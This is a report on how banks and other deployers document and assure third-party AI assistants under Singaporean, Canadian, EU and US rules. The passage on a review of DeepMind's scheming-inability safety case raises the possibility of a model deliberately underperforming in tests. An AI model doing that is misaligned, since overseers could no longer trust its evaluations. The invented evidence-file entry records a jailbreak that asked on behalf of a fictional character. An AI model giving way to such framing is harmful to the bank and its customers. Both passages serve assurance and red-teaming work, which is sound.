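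Under new guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), financial institutions remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). MAS took the same position in its November 2025 draft of the guidelines. In that draft, it also expected institutions' controls over third-party AI to be adequate for the risk, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

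The draft also called for compensatory testing, in which the institution runs its own tests when a vendor discloses too little. A bank planning for 2028 should check the wording on this point in the final guidelines before designing its programme around the draft. Compensatory testing is useful under any regime because it is a practical form of the "alternative ways to analyze" a vendor that the OCC described in 2020.

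Compensatory testing works well for anything the bank can observe itself. To replace the missing figure on blocked fee questions, the bank could send the vendor 2,000 past questions with personal data removed. If the classifiers block 12 of them, the block rate is 0.6%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3% to 1%.

Testing works badly for very rare failures. To show that a fault affects fewer than one conversation in 100,000, the bank would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. A vendor that handles ten million conversations a day would see about 100 cases of a fault that occurs at that rate every day, if it looked for them. Testing also can't reveal facts that never appear in an answer, such as which of the vendor's employees can read stored conversations, or whether the vendor deletes those conversations on time.

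### Canada's broader definition of a model

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) includes AI and machine learning methods in its general guidance on models, Guideline E-23. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated financial institutions, which include banks, insurers and trust companies. A bank using the same assistant in Toronto and New York would therefore have to treat it as a model in Canada, while the April guidance in the United States does not cover it.

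Under E-23, an institution should keep an inventory of its models, give each a risk rating and manage it from the decision to build or buy it until it is retired. The rating determines how much documentation, review and monitoring a model needs. The institution should apply the same framework to models from vendors.

Model reviewers traditionally examine a model's design and data as well as its results, but a bank that rents a language model can see neither the design nor the data. Its reviewers would have to rely mostly on tests of the results and on limits outside the model. They would also have to explain why these are enough for the intended use, which is easier for an assistant that answers questions about fees than for one that decides who gets a mortgage.

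### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the only law here written specifically for AI, divides duties between the company that supplies a system (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). For example, a bank in Lyon that buys a finished product to score loan applicants, a use on the high-risk list, is a deployer.

Article 13 requires the product's provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and the human oversight it needs. Under Article 26, the bank must follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Breaches of Article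 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Two of the duties in Article 26 apply only to what the deployer controls, which matters for any deployer that depends on a vendor. The bank must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative, and it must keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months. It would have to answer for the income figures it enters, but not for the data the vendor used to train the product.

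Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The Lyon bank would have to describe how and how often it will use the product, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will supervise the product and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. It can use the information the provider supplied under Article 13 to judge the possible harm.

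These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved their start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Lyon bank has about a year to collect what it needs from its vendor.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A provider's duties are much heavier than a deployer's and include risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment before the system goes into use.

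The last situation is the easiest to get into by accident. Suppose the Lyon bank also bought a general chatbot to answer questions about its branches. A manager adds a line to the instructions telling the chatbot to ask applicants about their income and tell them whether they qualify for a loan. The software is unchanged, but its purpose is now credit assessment, which makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system.

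The bank in the running example is in a different position because it built its own assistant. The Act treats an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name as that system's provider, even if someone else supplied the model. For an assistant that only answers questions about accounts and refunds small fees, the consequences are slight, and the main duty is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. If the bank added credit assessment, it would face the full set of provider duties from the start.

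Article 25 requires the original provider to give information and reasonable technical access to an organisation that takes over its role. This obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which a vendor can do with a sentence in its terms of use. A bank that overlooked the sentence and made the system high-risk would have to give the authorities documents that it had no right to demand from the vendor, and it would probably also be in breach of contract.

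### Disclosure rules for hospitals

Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required developers of certified health record software to show users 31 "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supply, such as a tool's intended use, the data behind it and the results of tests for accuracy and fairness. A hospital can use them to judge whether a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was tested on patients like its own.

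In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the source attributes as part of a wider effort to deregulate health software. A hospital would therefore do better to write the same list of attributes into its contracts than to base its compliance on the rule.

A separate rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. They must do this whether or not their vendors have to disclose anything.

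The first rule obliged the software developer to provide information, and the second obliged the hospital to act on what it could find out. If the first is removed, a hospital could still compare a sepsis tool's error rates for men and women among its own patients. But those rates would not show whether the tool used sex as a factor, because different error rates can have other causes. The "reasonable efforts" standard would give the hospital some protection but do little for a patient who got a wrong result.

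### The regimes compared

| Regime | Whom it covers | Status | What it looks for | From when | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | Banks, mainly above $30 billion | Guidance, not enforceable | Sound validation and monitoring; excludes generative and agentic AI | April 2026 | Covers vendors' products |
| OCC framework | Examiners of national banks | Aid for examiners | Sixteen components, including four on assurance | November 2026 | Vendor risk is part of assurance |
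| Proposed US third-party guidance | Banks and credit unions | Draft, non-binding | Reasonable judgement about the largest risks | Not yet final | Bank stays liable; other factors may offset missing information |
| Singapore guidelines | All financial institutions | Guidelines | Oversight and risk systems, then life cycle controls and capability | October 2027 and October 2028 | Institution is accountable for third-party AI |
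| Canada's E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions | Guideline | Inventory, risk ratings, review and monitoring | May 2027 | Same framework for vendors' models |
| EU AI Act | Deployers of high-risk systems | Law, with fines | Use as instructed, oversight, logs; for some, a rights assessment | December 2027 and August 2028 | Provider must supply instructions for use |
| US Section 1557 rule | Health organisations with federal funding | Law | Reasonable efforts against discrimination | May 2025 | No duty on vendors |

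A bank active in several of these places could reuse most of its preparation. Test results, an inventory, a named person in charge and a record of dealings with the vendor would be useful almost everywhere. The requirements that don't overlap, such as the rights assessment, are mostly European and depend on what the bank uses AI for.

### Who should have to prove what

Banks object that supervisors ask them for proof that only vendors have. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report on third-party risk management by several trade groups, discusses using the Bank Service Company Act to hold vendors accountable. That law lets federal bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. If regulators examined the vendor directly, they would not have to ask each bank to describe the inner workings of a system it cannot inspect.

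The July update to Fable 5's safeguards shows why banks find the present arrangement unfair. After the change, a bank using the model would have had to find out for itself how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocked and explain the result to an examiner, while the vendor would not have had to explain anything to that examiner.

The present arrangement is also wasteful. If 500 banks use the same model and each spends 400 hours investigating the same classifier, they spend 200,000 hours in total on heavily overlapping questions. The vendor could answer many of those questions once for all the banks, using far better data.

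Supervisors can reply that the bank chose to let a language model talk to its customers, decided what the assistant could do, and keeps the savings. The bank also knows things the vendor does not, such as which of its fees confuse people and what its rule on investment advice permits. If it could answer every question with "ask the vendor", it would have little reason to choose carefully, and a customer who received a false answer would be left between two companies blaming each other.

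That reply is more convincing about how an organisation uses a product than about which product it chooses. A buyer can refuse a product with poor disclosure only if a better one exists. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that vendors disclose less than they used to, and a bank that wants false positive rates for its kind of traffic may find that no leading vendor publishes them. A large AI company will not change its policy to keep one mid-sized bank as a customer.

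However, the bank can decline a particular use of the assistant without declining the whole product. It can leave credit assessment to its existing systems or have staff approve every refund. If it cannot get the facts it would need to justify a risky use, regulators can reasonably expect it to at least limit the assistant to safer ones.

The burden of proof should therefore depend on the fact in question. The bank should have to prove facts that depend on its own use, such as how often its assistant recommends a bond fund, because it can test these and the vendor can't know them. The vendor should have to prove facts that are the same for all its customers but that they can't observe, such as how it stores conversations, when it updates its classifiers and how often very rare faults occur. It is fair to require compensatory testing from the bank for the first kind of fact but not the second,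 which the bank can't prove however much it spends.

Of the regimes compared here, the AI Act comes closest to this division, because it requires providers to supply instructions and limits what deployers must answer for. But it does so only for high-risk systems, and the exception in Article 25 lets a vendor withdraw its help just when a deployer takes on the most work. Guidance for banks in Singapore, Canada and the United States applies directly to the bank and reaches the vendor only through the contract, and a small bank has to accept whatever contract the vendor offers.

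Regulators have other ways to check vendors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial companies since January 2025, lets European supervisors oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical. The first 19, named in November 2025, included the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. In the United States, the FDIC wants an independent body to help certify that vendors meet the guidance on third-party risk, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Either approach could spare hundreds of banks from asking the same questions about storage and security, but each bank would still need to find out how its own assistant behaves.

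A bank can reduce how much it needs its vendor to prove. If it cannot establish how long the vendor keeps conversations, it can remove names and account numbers from them before sending them. An examiner may still ask about the vendor's storage, but the answer will matter much less because the vendor will not hold those details.

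## What a compliance evidence file should contain

An evidence file is the organised set of records a deployer uses to show that its safeguards exist and work, and that somebody maintains them. Most of its readers will not have seen the tests. An examiner who asks how the bank prevents its assistant from giving investment advice, for example, will probably read the bank's records rather than test the assistant.

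### What turns a record into evidence

A screenshot of a settings page with the refund limit at $50 proves only that somebody once typed the number 50. To show that the limit works, the bank has to connect five things:

1. A claim that a reader can check: without staff approval, the assistant refunds a customer at most $50 a day.
2. The safeguard behind it: the refund service adds up the day's refunds and holds any request that would exceed the limit.
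3. A test or log: engineers made 200 attempts to exceed the limit, including split and simultaneous refunds, and the service held all 200.
4. The date of the test and the version of every part of the system at the time.
5. The name of the person who read the result and accepted it.

Without the claim, nobody can tell which result would have counted as a failure. If the entry does not name the safeguard, a good result may be credited to the wrong one. For example, the model may have declined all 200 requests itself, so the refund service never had to hold any. A result without a version may describe a system that the vendor has since changed. If nobody approved the result, a report with 11 failures looks the same whether the bank accepted or overlooked them.

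The bank also has to keep old entries. If a customer complains in March about an answer from November, the bank will need to check the settings that were in place in November.

### Assurance cases

Engineers in fields such as aviation formalise this chain as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated goal in a stated use. When the goal is safety, they usually call it a safety case. They divide the main claim into smaller claims until a test or a log can support each one.

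For the bank, the main claim might be that the assistant is safe enough to answer customers' questions about their accounts. That claim depends on separate claims about investment advice, customer data, refunds and fees. The claim about advice depends in turn on three smaller ones: the model seldom recommends an investment, the output filter catches most of the recommendations the model does write, and staff notice if either rate changes. Each of these needs an entry with all five links. The assurance case adds the reasons the smaller claims together support the larger one.

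*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups the arguments in such cases by whether they rest on a formal risk assessment, a comparison with another system, what the system is unable or unwilling to do, or conformity with a standard. The refund limit supports an argument from inability, because the refund service will not pay more than the limit whatever the model writes. The claim that the assistant follows the rule on investment advice can only rest on test results. Conformity is the weakest of these grounds for a claim about behaviour, since a team can follow every step of a procedure and still build an assistant that breaks the rule by recommending bond funds.

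The main weakness of an assurance case is that it can be well organised and still be wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a published argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to pursue hidden goals. The reviewers objected that the developer had not ruled out the possibility that the model deliberately underperformed in the tests. They found one set of tests too narrow, and the tests in another set less independent of one another than their number suggested. They also saw a gap between the evidence and the claim, because the tests measured behaviour in particular tasks while the claim was about the model's underlying abilities.

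That last gap is smaller for the bank because its claim is about behaviour, but its file could be wrong for a simpler reason, which is that the bank's rule defines investments as only shares, bonds, funds and cryptocurrencies. If the assistant tells a customer to put her savings into gold, the filter will pass the answer, and a grader who follows the rule will mark it as correct. The chain of evidence would be complete even though the customer had received investment advice.

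The reviewers recommend writing counter-cases, which are arguments that the evidence does not justify the claim, and wrote three themselves. A bank employee who did not build the assistant could spend a day writing one and would have a good chance of finding the gold. Engineers call a doubt that could undermine an assurance case a defeater, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about describing and managing them. Even a plain list of doubts would help the bank, if it records who raised each one and how the bank answered it.

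### What the vendor's documents can support

Vendors' documents describe the parts of the system that the bank cannot inspect. They belong in the file, but each supports only certain claims.

A developer's model card typically summarises a model's training, known risks and scores on standard tests, and a system card usually also covers the safeguards around the model. The bank can use these cards to show that it knew of a published weakness and tested for it, but not to show how its own assistant performs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between developers' performance claims and results in independent deployments. One possible reason is that the test questions were in the model's training data, and Wan and colleagues found that developers' reporting of such overlap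 is weak.

Instructions for use describe a particular product in more detail, but the EU's AI Act will not require them for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a deployer depends on its contract or the vendor's goodwill to get them. If the instructions for a credit-scoring product give its accuracy only for salaried applicants, a bank that follows them can show that it used the product as intended, but it has no accuracy figure for self-employed applicants.

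Article 53 of the AI Act already applies. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build AI systems on it enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The developer can still protect trade secrets. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. RGPD's *Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* reproduces the list of minimum contents, which begins with the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date and methods of distribution.

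The Act calls a company that builds on someone else's model a downstream provider. The bank built its assistant itself, so it would be a downstream provider if it offered the assistant in the EU. A bank that bought a finished chatbot would not be one and would have to ask the chatbot's maker for the same information.

The *Model Documentation Form* is a template for meeting this duty. It specifies whether each item goes to the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Downstream providers receive the model's name and release date, a size range, the intended uses, the acceptable use policy and the technical means of integration. Evidence of the model's authenticity, such as the address of the service, goes only to the authorities, although it could help a customer that suspects a reseller of substituting a cheaper model. The form has no field for tests of safeguards or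 for how often classifiers block harmless requests. A completed form therefore supports the bank's inventory but provides almost no evidence of whether a safeguard works.

The form is part of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a voluntary code for model developers. Signatories promise to update the documentation when the model changes, to keep old versions for ten years after release and, except in unusual circumstances, to answer a downstream provider's request for further necessary information within 14 days. The bank could use the last promise to ask how often the vendor's classifiers block questions about bank fees. The vendor might reply that the figure is a trade secret, or that it describes the service around the model rather than the model. It is unclear who would be right, but the bank should file the answer either way. Signing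 the code is not conclusive evidence that a vendor complies with the Act.

The EU has begun to enforce these duties. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which downstream providers can report developers they believe have broken the rules.

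US federal agencies ask for documents of their own when they buy language models. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, requires them to request at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards
- guides for users
- a way to report bad outputs

For some uses, an agency may ask for more, including the instructions built into the system, the types of output that filters restrict, and test methods and results. A reseller may have to disclose any classifiers, prompts or filters it has added.

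M-26-04 is in force until 11 December 2027, unless the budget office extends it, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) followed in May with mandatory documentation standards and contract terms. The memo implements an executive order that requires models to be truthful and politically neutral, so a vendor's compliance with it does not show how its model handles investment advice or customer data.

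M-26-04 gives a bank no rights, but the bank can ask its vendor for the documents on the memo's list. A vendor that sells to the government should already have many of them, which makes them harder to refuse to other customers. The question about additions by resellers is particularly useful to a bank that gets its model through a reseller. The memo also tells agencies to make the documentation requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A large bank could negotiate a similar clause, though a small one probably could not.

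### How complete these documents are

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. The documents used 947 different section names, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 labels. A compliance officer who compares two vendors by searching for the same heading in both documents will therefore often miss information that one of them lists under a different heading.

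The same study scored the documentation of 50 models for completeness, giving the most weight to safety. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The largest gaps were in information about tests for deception, false statements and child safety. False statements matter most to the bank, because an invented fee is the assistant's most likely serious mistake. Language models did the scoring, and they checked only whether information was present, not whether it was true.

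*Learning From the Best* (2026) looked at 18 cards of popular models and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. It searched for keywords, so it could not distinguish a careful account of a model's limits from a standard warning. The documentation features that mattered most in its analysis of popular models help developers understand a model, try it, trace it to related work and cite it. A compliance officer wants to know how the model fails, and nothing in the study suggests that explaining this makes a card popular.

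Completeness is much easier to measure than use. A researcher can count a card's headings automatically, but has to watch people at work to learn whether the card ever changed a decision. The bank can track use in its own file by noting, next to each vendor document, which test or setting it led to. If a document has led to none after a year, the bank should ask why it collects that document.

### Standards for AI documentation

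NIST is trying to make such documents more uniform. In July 2026 it published a draft by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, with one template for datasets and one for models. The model template has eight fields:

- identification
- intended use
- usage rights
- design
- training
- evaluation
- maintenance
- governance

The basic template requires only identification. Governance is recommended, and the other six fields are optional. These include evaluation, so a vendor could conform to the template without publishing any test results. A more detailed default version adds subfields and further requirements, but organisations may modify or replace it.

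The draft covers only the model and excludes classifiers that check its output. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation of whole systems is less mature, and that NIST has found no principled way to decide which components to include. The missing classifiers are the largest gap for a deployer, because they cause many of the blocks its customers notice. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the advocacy group asked for clearer guidance on systems when NIST published an earlier outline.

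NIST took comments until 16 September and says the next revision may be final. It will then submit the text to the committee that represents the United States in the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. An international standard would follow only if both bodies accept the proposal and agree on a text, and it would be voluntary. A supplier that advertises documentation "to the NIST standard" is currently referring to a draft. For a second document, on testing AI systems, NIST has produced only an outline.

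*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) measures how closely the headings and vocabulary of Hugging Face model cards match those in NIST's draft template. A close match would make the cards easier to search and compare, but would not show that their contents are correct.

### The deployer's own records

The bank has to write most of the file itself. The table lists nine kinds of record, with invented examples.

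| Record | What it must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and prohibited uses | What the assistant is for, what it must not do, and when staff must review or suspend it | Explains fees; gives no investment advice; makes no credit decisions |
| System inventory | Every model, fallback model, host, filter, tool and data source, with version and owner | Fixed model ID; filter policy 6; refund tool 3 |
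| Safeguard settings | Each current and earlier value, who changed it and why | Filter threshold lowered from 0.7 to 0.6 on 2 October after a miss |
| Test reports | The pass mark and when the bank set it, the source and number of cases, every failure, the interval | 7 failures in 1,000 conversations |
| Logs | What the software records and omits, how long the bank keeps it, who can read it | Stop reason and answering model for every request |
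| Incidents | What happened, how many customers it affected, how the bank noticed, what the bank changed | The assistant quoted an old fee to 212 customers over two days |
| Human review | Requests, approvals, rejections, and the catch rate on planted errors | Reviewers rejected 30 of 40 planted errors |
| Changes and revalidation | What changed, which tests the bank reran, and what it decided | New vendor classifier; quick test the same day; no action |
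| Accepted gaps | What the bank does not know or cannot prevent, why it accepts this, who decided and until when | The vendor does not disclose its false positive rate for fee questions |

According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework for examiners of national banks, the first record may also cover who or what is allowed to use the system, which data it can use and which actions it can take. The bank can link its inventory to these limits. If an engineer then adds a tool, the inventory will no longer match the stated purpose, and somebody has to approve the tool or remove it.

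The bank can start its list of safeguards from the spreadsheet that accompanies the Singapore banks' handbook on guardrails. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the spreadsheet explains each guardrail, shows where it fits in the life of a system and gives examples of specific controls.

Test reports need the strictest rules, because the engineers who write them usually want the release to go ahead. Suppose the assistant recommends an investment in 2% of the conversations where a customer asks for a recommendation, and the test allows at most 11 such failures in 1,000 conversations. The assistant has about a 2% chance of passing by luck. If the team runs the test on five fresh samples and files only the best result, that chance rises to about 10%. The file should therefore list every run, including those the team abandoned. Past failures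 also show that the test can detect a fault.

An accepted gap needs an end date. Without one, a decision to tolerate a problem for three months can become permanent if the person who made it changes jobs.

### A full entry for the rule on investment advice

This is how the bank might document one rule. All the results are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In ordinary English-language traffic, the assistant recommends an investment in at most 2% of conversations in which a customer asks for a recommendation. The filter blocks at most 0.5% of all other conversations. |
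| Safeguards | System prompt 14 tells the model to decline. The output filter applies policy 6, with a threshold of 0.6, to the question and answer together. Staff take over after a block. |
| System tested | Fixed model ID, with the live service's host and fallback settings; prompt 14; policy 6; tools release 3 |
| Pass marks | The upper end of each 95% interval must be within the limit. Set on 2 November 2026. |
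| Test of the whole system | 9–11 November 2026. 1,000 held-back conversations with a request for a recommendation; two compliance employees read every answer. 7 recommendations: 0.7%, interval 0.3% to 1.4%. Pass. |
| Test of false positives | Same dates. 2,400 other conversations, 4 blocked: 0.17%, interval up to 0.43%. Pass. |
| Test of the filter alone | 300 recommendations written by staff; the filter missed 15: 5%, interval about 3% to 8% |
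| Deliberate attacks | Two employees tried for a week. One got a recommendation after 40 minutes by asking on behalf of a character in a novel. |
| Remaining risk | At 1,000 such requests a year, about 7 recommendations, plausibly up to 14. A determined customer can get one. Policy 6 does not cover gold or property. Other languages are untested. |
| Response | Staff read 50 conversations about investments each month and correct any recommendation with the customer. The policy's owner adds gold and property by 31 January 2027. The service offers the assistant in English only. |
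| Approval | Head of customer compliance, who did not build the assistant, 16 November 2026 |
| Valid until | 16 May 2027, or the next change that requires full tests |

The claim is deliberately limited to ordinary traffic, so the successful attack does not contradict it. The entry still includes the attack because the person who approves the release has to know about it. The entry does not rely on the vendor's classifiers, which have no category for investment advice.

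The entry includes a test of the filter alone because the overall result also depends on the model. If the filter also misses 5% of the model's recommendations, seven misses mean the model wrote about 140 recommendations and the filter stopped 133. If a new model wrote 400, about 20 would get past the same filter, and the failure rate would reach the 2% limit.

The bank can also use the calculation as an early warning. At present the filter should block about 13% of conversations in which a customer asks for a recommendation. The bank can count those blocks every day without grading any answers, and a rise towards 40% would be a reason to run the full tests at once. The figures are rough because the staff's recommendations may be easier or harder for the filter to catch than the model's.

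### An entry that fails

A weaker file might deal with the same rule like this:

> The assistant complies with all requirements on investment advice. Evidence: the vendor's certificate for responsible AI management, valid until 2028. Approved by the project team.

A bank's evidence file might mark its customer assistant as "Complies" with one of the bank's rules, cite the vendor's certificate and its expiry date, and record the project team's approval. This entry names no safeguard, and "Complies" sets no limit that a test could show the assistant had exceeded. The certificate may be genuine, but it covers how the vendor runs its own organisation, and the vendor has never seen the bank's rule. The expiry date is unrelated to the version of the assistant that customers are using. The project team has also approved its own work.

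A reader can test any entry by asking what in it would change if the safeguard stopped working. If an engineer switched off the bank's output filter, the full entry would show a failure at the next test and a daily block count of zero, while the weak entry would stay the same until 2028.

The bank can still file the certificate. It belongs in the inventory, next to the vendor's name. There it may support a claim about something the certificate covers, such as how the vendor controls its employees' access to stored data.

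### Logs, privacy and retention

Conversation logs are among the bank's best evidence and also among its most sensitive data. The examiners' framework treats prompts, outputs and logs as new data that a bank may need to govern. Its privacy section includes collecting as little data as possible and deleting it on time. But more than a year passed between Jake Moffatt's question to Air Canada's chatbot and the tribunal's decision. In a similar dispute, a bank that deletes every conversation after 30 days could not show what its assistant had told the customer.

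The bank can resolve much of this conflict by setting different retention periods for different records. If it removes personal data from the test cases, then test results, settings and daily counts contain little or none, so it can keep them for years. It might delete ordinary conversations after 90 days but keep any that are part of a complaint or incident until the matter is closed. The law may set a minimum or maximum period for some of these records, and the file should state which ones.

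The bank should keep a random sample of unblocked conversations as well as the blocked ones, because any harmful conversations the filter missed will be among them. It should remove names from the sample, and it can replace account numbers with consistent stand-ins, such as "account A, belonging to customer 1", which don't identify anyone. If it deleted the account numbers instead, nobody could see whether the assistant had shown one customer another's number.

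### Detail and security

A file that contains the exact filter policy, the threshold and the wording of every successful attack would help anyone who wanted to misuse the assistant. Amironesei and Dunietz describe the same problem with public documents, where information that helps legitimate readers can also help attackers. They suggest writing different versions for different audiences to keep documents readable, and the bank can do the same for security.

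The main file would state that one of two employees got a recommendation after 40 minutes and describe what the bank did about it. A restricted annex would hold the wording. An examiner or auditor could read the annex on the bank's premises, and the bank would log who opened it. The main file should always disclose that a weakness exists, because the person who approves the assistant may see nothing else.

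### Paperwork that informs nobody

Incidents tend to add forms to the file, and forms are rarely removed. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that the more thorough a document is, the harder it is to keep current. If the file has 40 entries and staff type the system prompt's version number into each by hand, one new prompt makes all 40 wrong. The bank's release software should instead record the version once, and the entries should link to that record.

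US bank supervisors have also given banks less reason to produce documents for their own sake. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the regulators say their August standards will focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. A missing signature should therefore matter less to an examiner than a refund tool without a daily limit. The bank still needs the records that would show the missing limit, but it can drop those that merely repeat a policy.

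NIST's draft advises organisations to write documentation as they work instead of at the end, and to divide the writing among the people who did each part. One coordinator collects the pieces and asks about the gaps. At the bank, the engineer who changes a threshold would take a minute to record the reason the same day, because a compliance officer reconstructing it six months later may need an afternoon and still get it wrong.

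The bank can check whether its file is usable by giving an employee from another department an hour to answer a few questions from it. Which filter policy was live on 3 October? How often did the assistant recommend an investment in the last test? Who accepted that rate, and when does the approval expire? If the employee can't answer, an examiner probably can't either, and the bank should reorganise the file before adding to it.

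## Independent audits and certificates

The evidence file comes from the bank and its vendor, and both want the assistant to stay in service. An independent audit adds the judgement of someone with less stake in the outcome. An auditor compares what an organisation claims or does with a set of requirements and reports the result. A certificate is a statement that an organisation or product met the requirements of a published standard.

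| Type | Who pays | What the auditor examines | Who may rely on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The bank, which employs the auditors | The assistant, its settings and its records | The bank's board; a supervisor may read the report |
| Outside audit for the bank | The bank | Whatever the contract specifies, within the bank's own access | The bank and anyone else the contract names |
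| Audit of the vendor | Usually the vendor | The vendor's controls, and sometimes its model | Customers who receive the report, usually in confidence |
| Certification | The organisation that wants the certificate | Whether it meets the standard | Anyone can see the certificate, but usually not the findings behind it |

Internal auditors know the bank's systems and can check the assistant every month, but they work for the same chief executive as the people who built it. An outside firm is more independent, but its report can still mislead if the wrong person decides what it checks. For example, the manager responsible for the assistant might hire a firm to check only answers about fees. The firm could truthfully report good results, and a reader might not notice that it hadn't checked investment advice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026)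 therefore tell auditors to confirm that a board committee or similar body oversees the assessment, so that the people who run an AI system can't influence it.

### What a vendor's SOC 2 report covers

Business customers routinely ask vendors for a SOC 2 report. For SOC reports, certified public accountants assess how a service company, such as a cloud host or payroll processor, protects customer data, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2026). The accountants examine controls, which are procedures or mechanisms that prevent or catch problems, such as a rule that two managers must approve an employee's access to stored conversations.

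SOC 2 examinations can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every report covers security, but the vendor chooses whether to include the other four. If the bank wants to know how its vendor handles stored conversations, it should check that the report includes confidentiality and privacy. It should also ask for a Type 2 report, which states whether the controls worked over a period of months, because a Type 1 report only states whether they were suitably designed on one date.

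Even a Type 2 report relies on samples. If one in 20 of several thousand access approvals is faulty, an auditor who checks 25 of them has a 28% chance of finding no faulty ones.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) is revising its current criteria, which were not written for language models. Its October 2026 draft adds "points of focus" on topics including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, although vendors may adopt them earlier. Under the existing criteria, points of focus help an auditor judge whether a control is adequate, but an organisation does not have to address every one. The bank will therefore still have to read what the auditor tested.

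### What the bank still has to prove

A SOC 2 report usually lists complementary user entity controls, which the vendor expects its customers to operate. The vendor's own controls achieve their purpose only in combination with these, but the vendor's auditor doesn't test the customer's controls because they are inside the customer's organisation. The examples in this table are invented but typical.

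| What the vendor does | What it expects of customers | What the bank would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts requests only with a valid API key | Keep keys secret and cancel those of departing staff | A list of keys and owners, with cancellation dates |
| Restricts its employees' access to stored conversations | Send only data they are allowed to share | Tests of the software that removes names and account numbers |
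| Separates each customer's data from the others' | Control what their own users can see | Failed attempts to open another person's account through the assistant |
| Announces changes to the service | Read the notices and assess the effects | Each notice, with the results of the tests that followed |
| Restores the service after an outage | Plan for interruptions | The date and result of the last switch to the second model |

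If an engineer leaves her job at the bank and keeps a copy of its API key, she can send requests in the bank's name, and the vendor's access control will accept them because the key is valid. The auditor's opinion of the vendor would still be correct, because the failure was the bank's.

Even if the bank met every expectation in the table, it would have shown only that it uses the vendor's service securely. It would still have to prove that the assistant follows the bank's own rules on fees, investment advice and refunds.

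The report may also exclude companies the vendor depends on, such as the host whose computers it rents. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to evaluate the whole supply chain, including these subcontractors. It also recommends tracking whether a vendor fixes the critical faults listed in its audit report and checking that the fixes work for the customer's own use. For example, if an auditor found that a vendor kept some conversations past their deletion date, the bank should ask whether its own were among them.

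### Certificates for a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to set goals, assess risks, check results and correct mistakes. A certifier would check whether the bank has a procedure for assessing AI risks, whether staff followed it for the assistant and whether managers acted on the findings. The certifier would not normally test whether the assistant gives investment advice.

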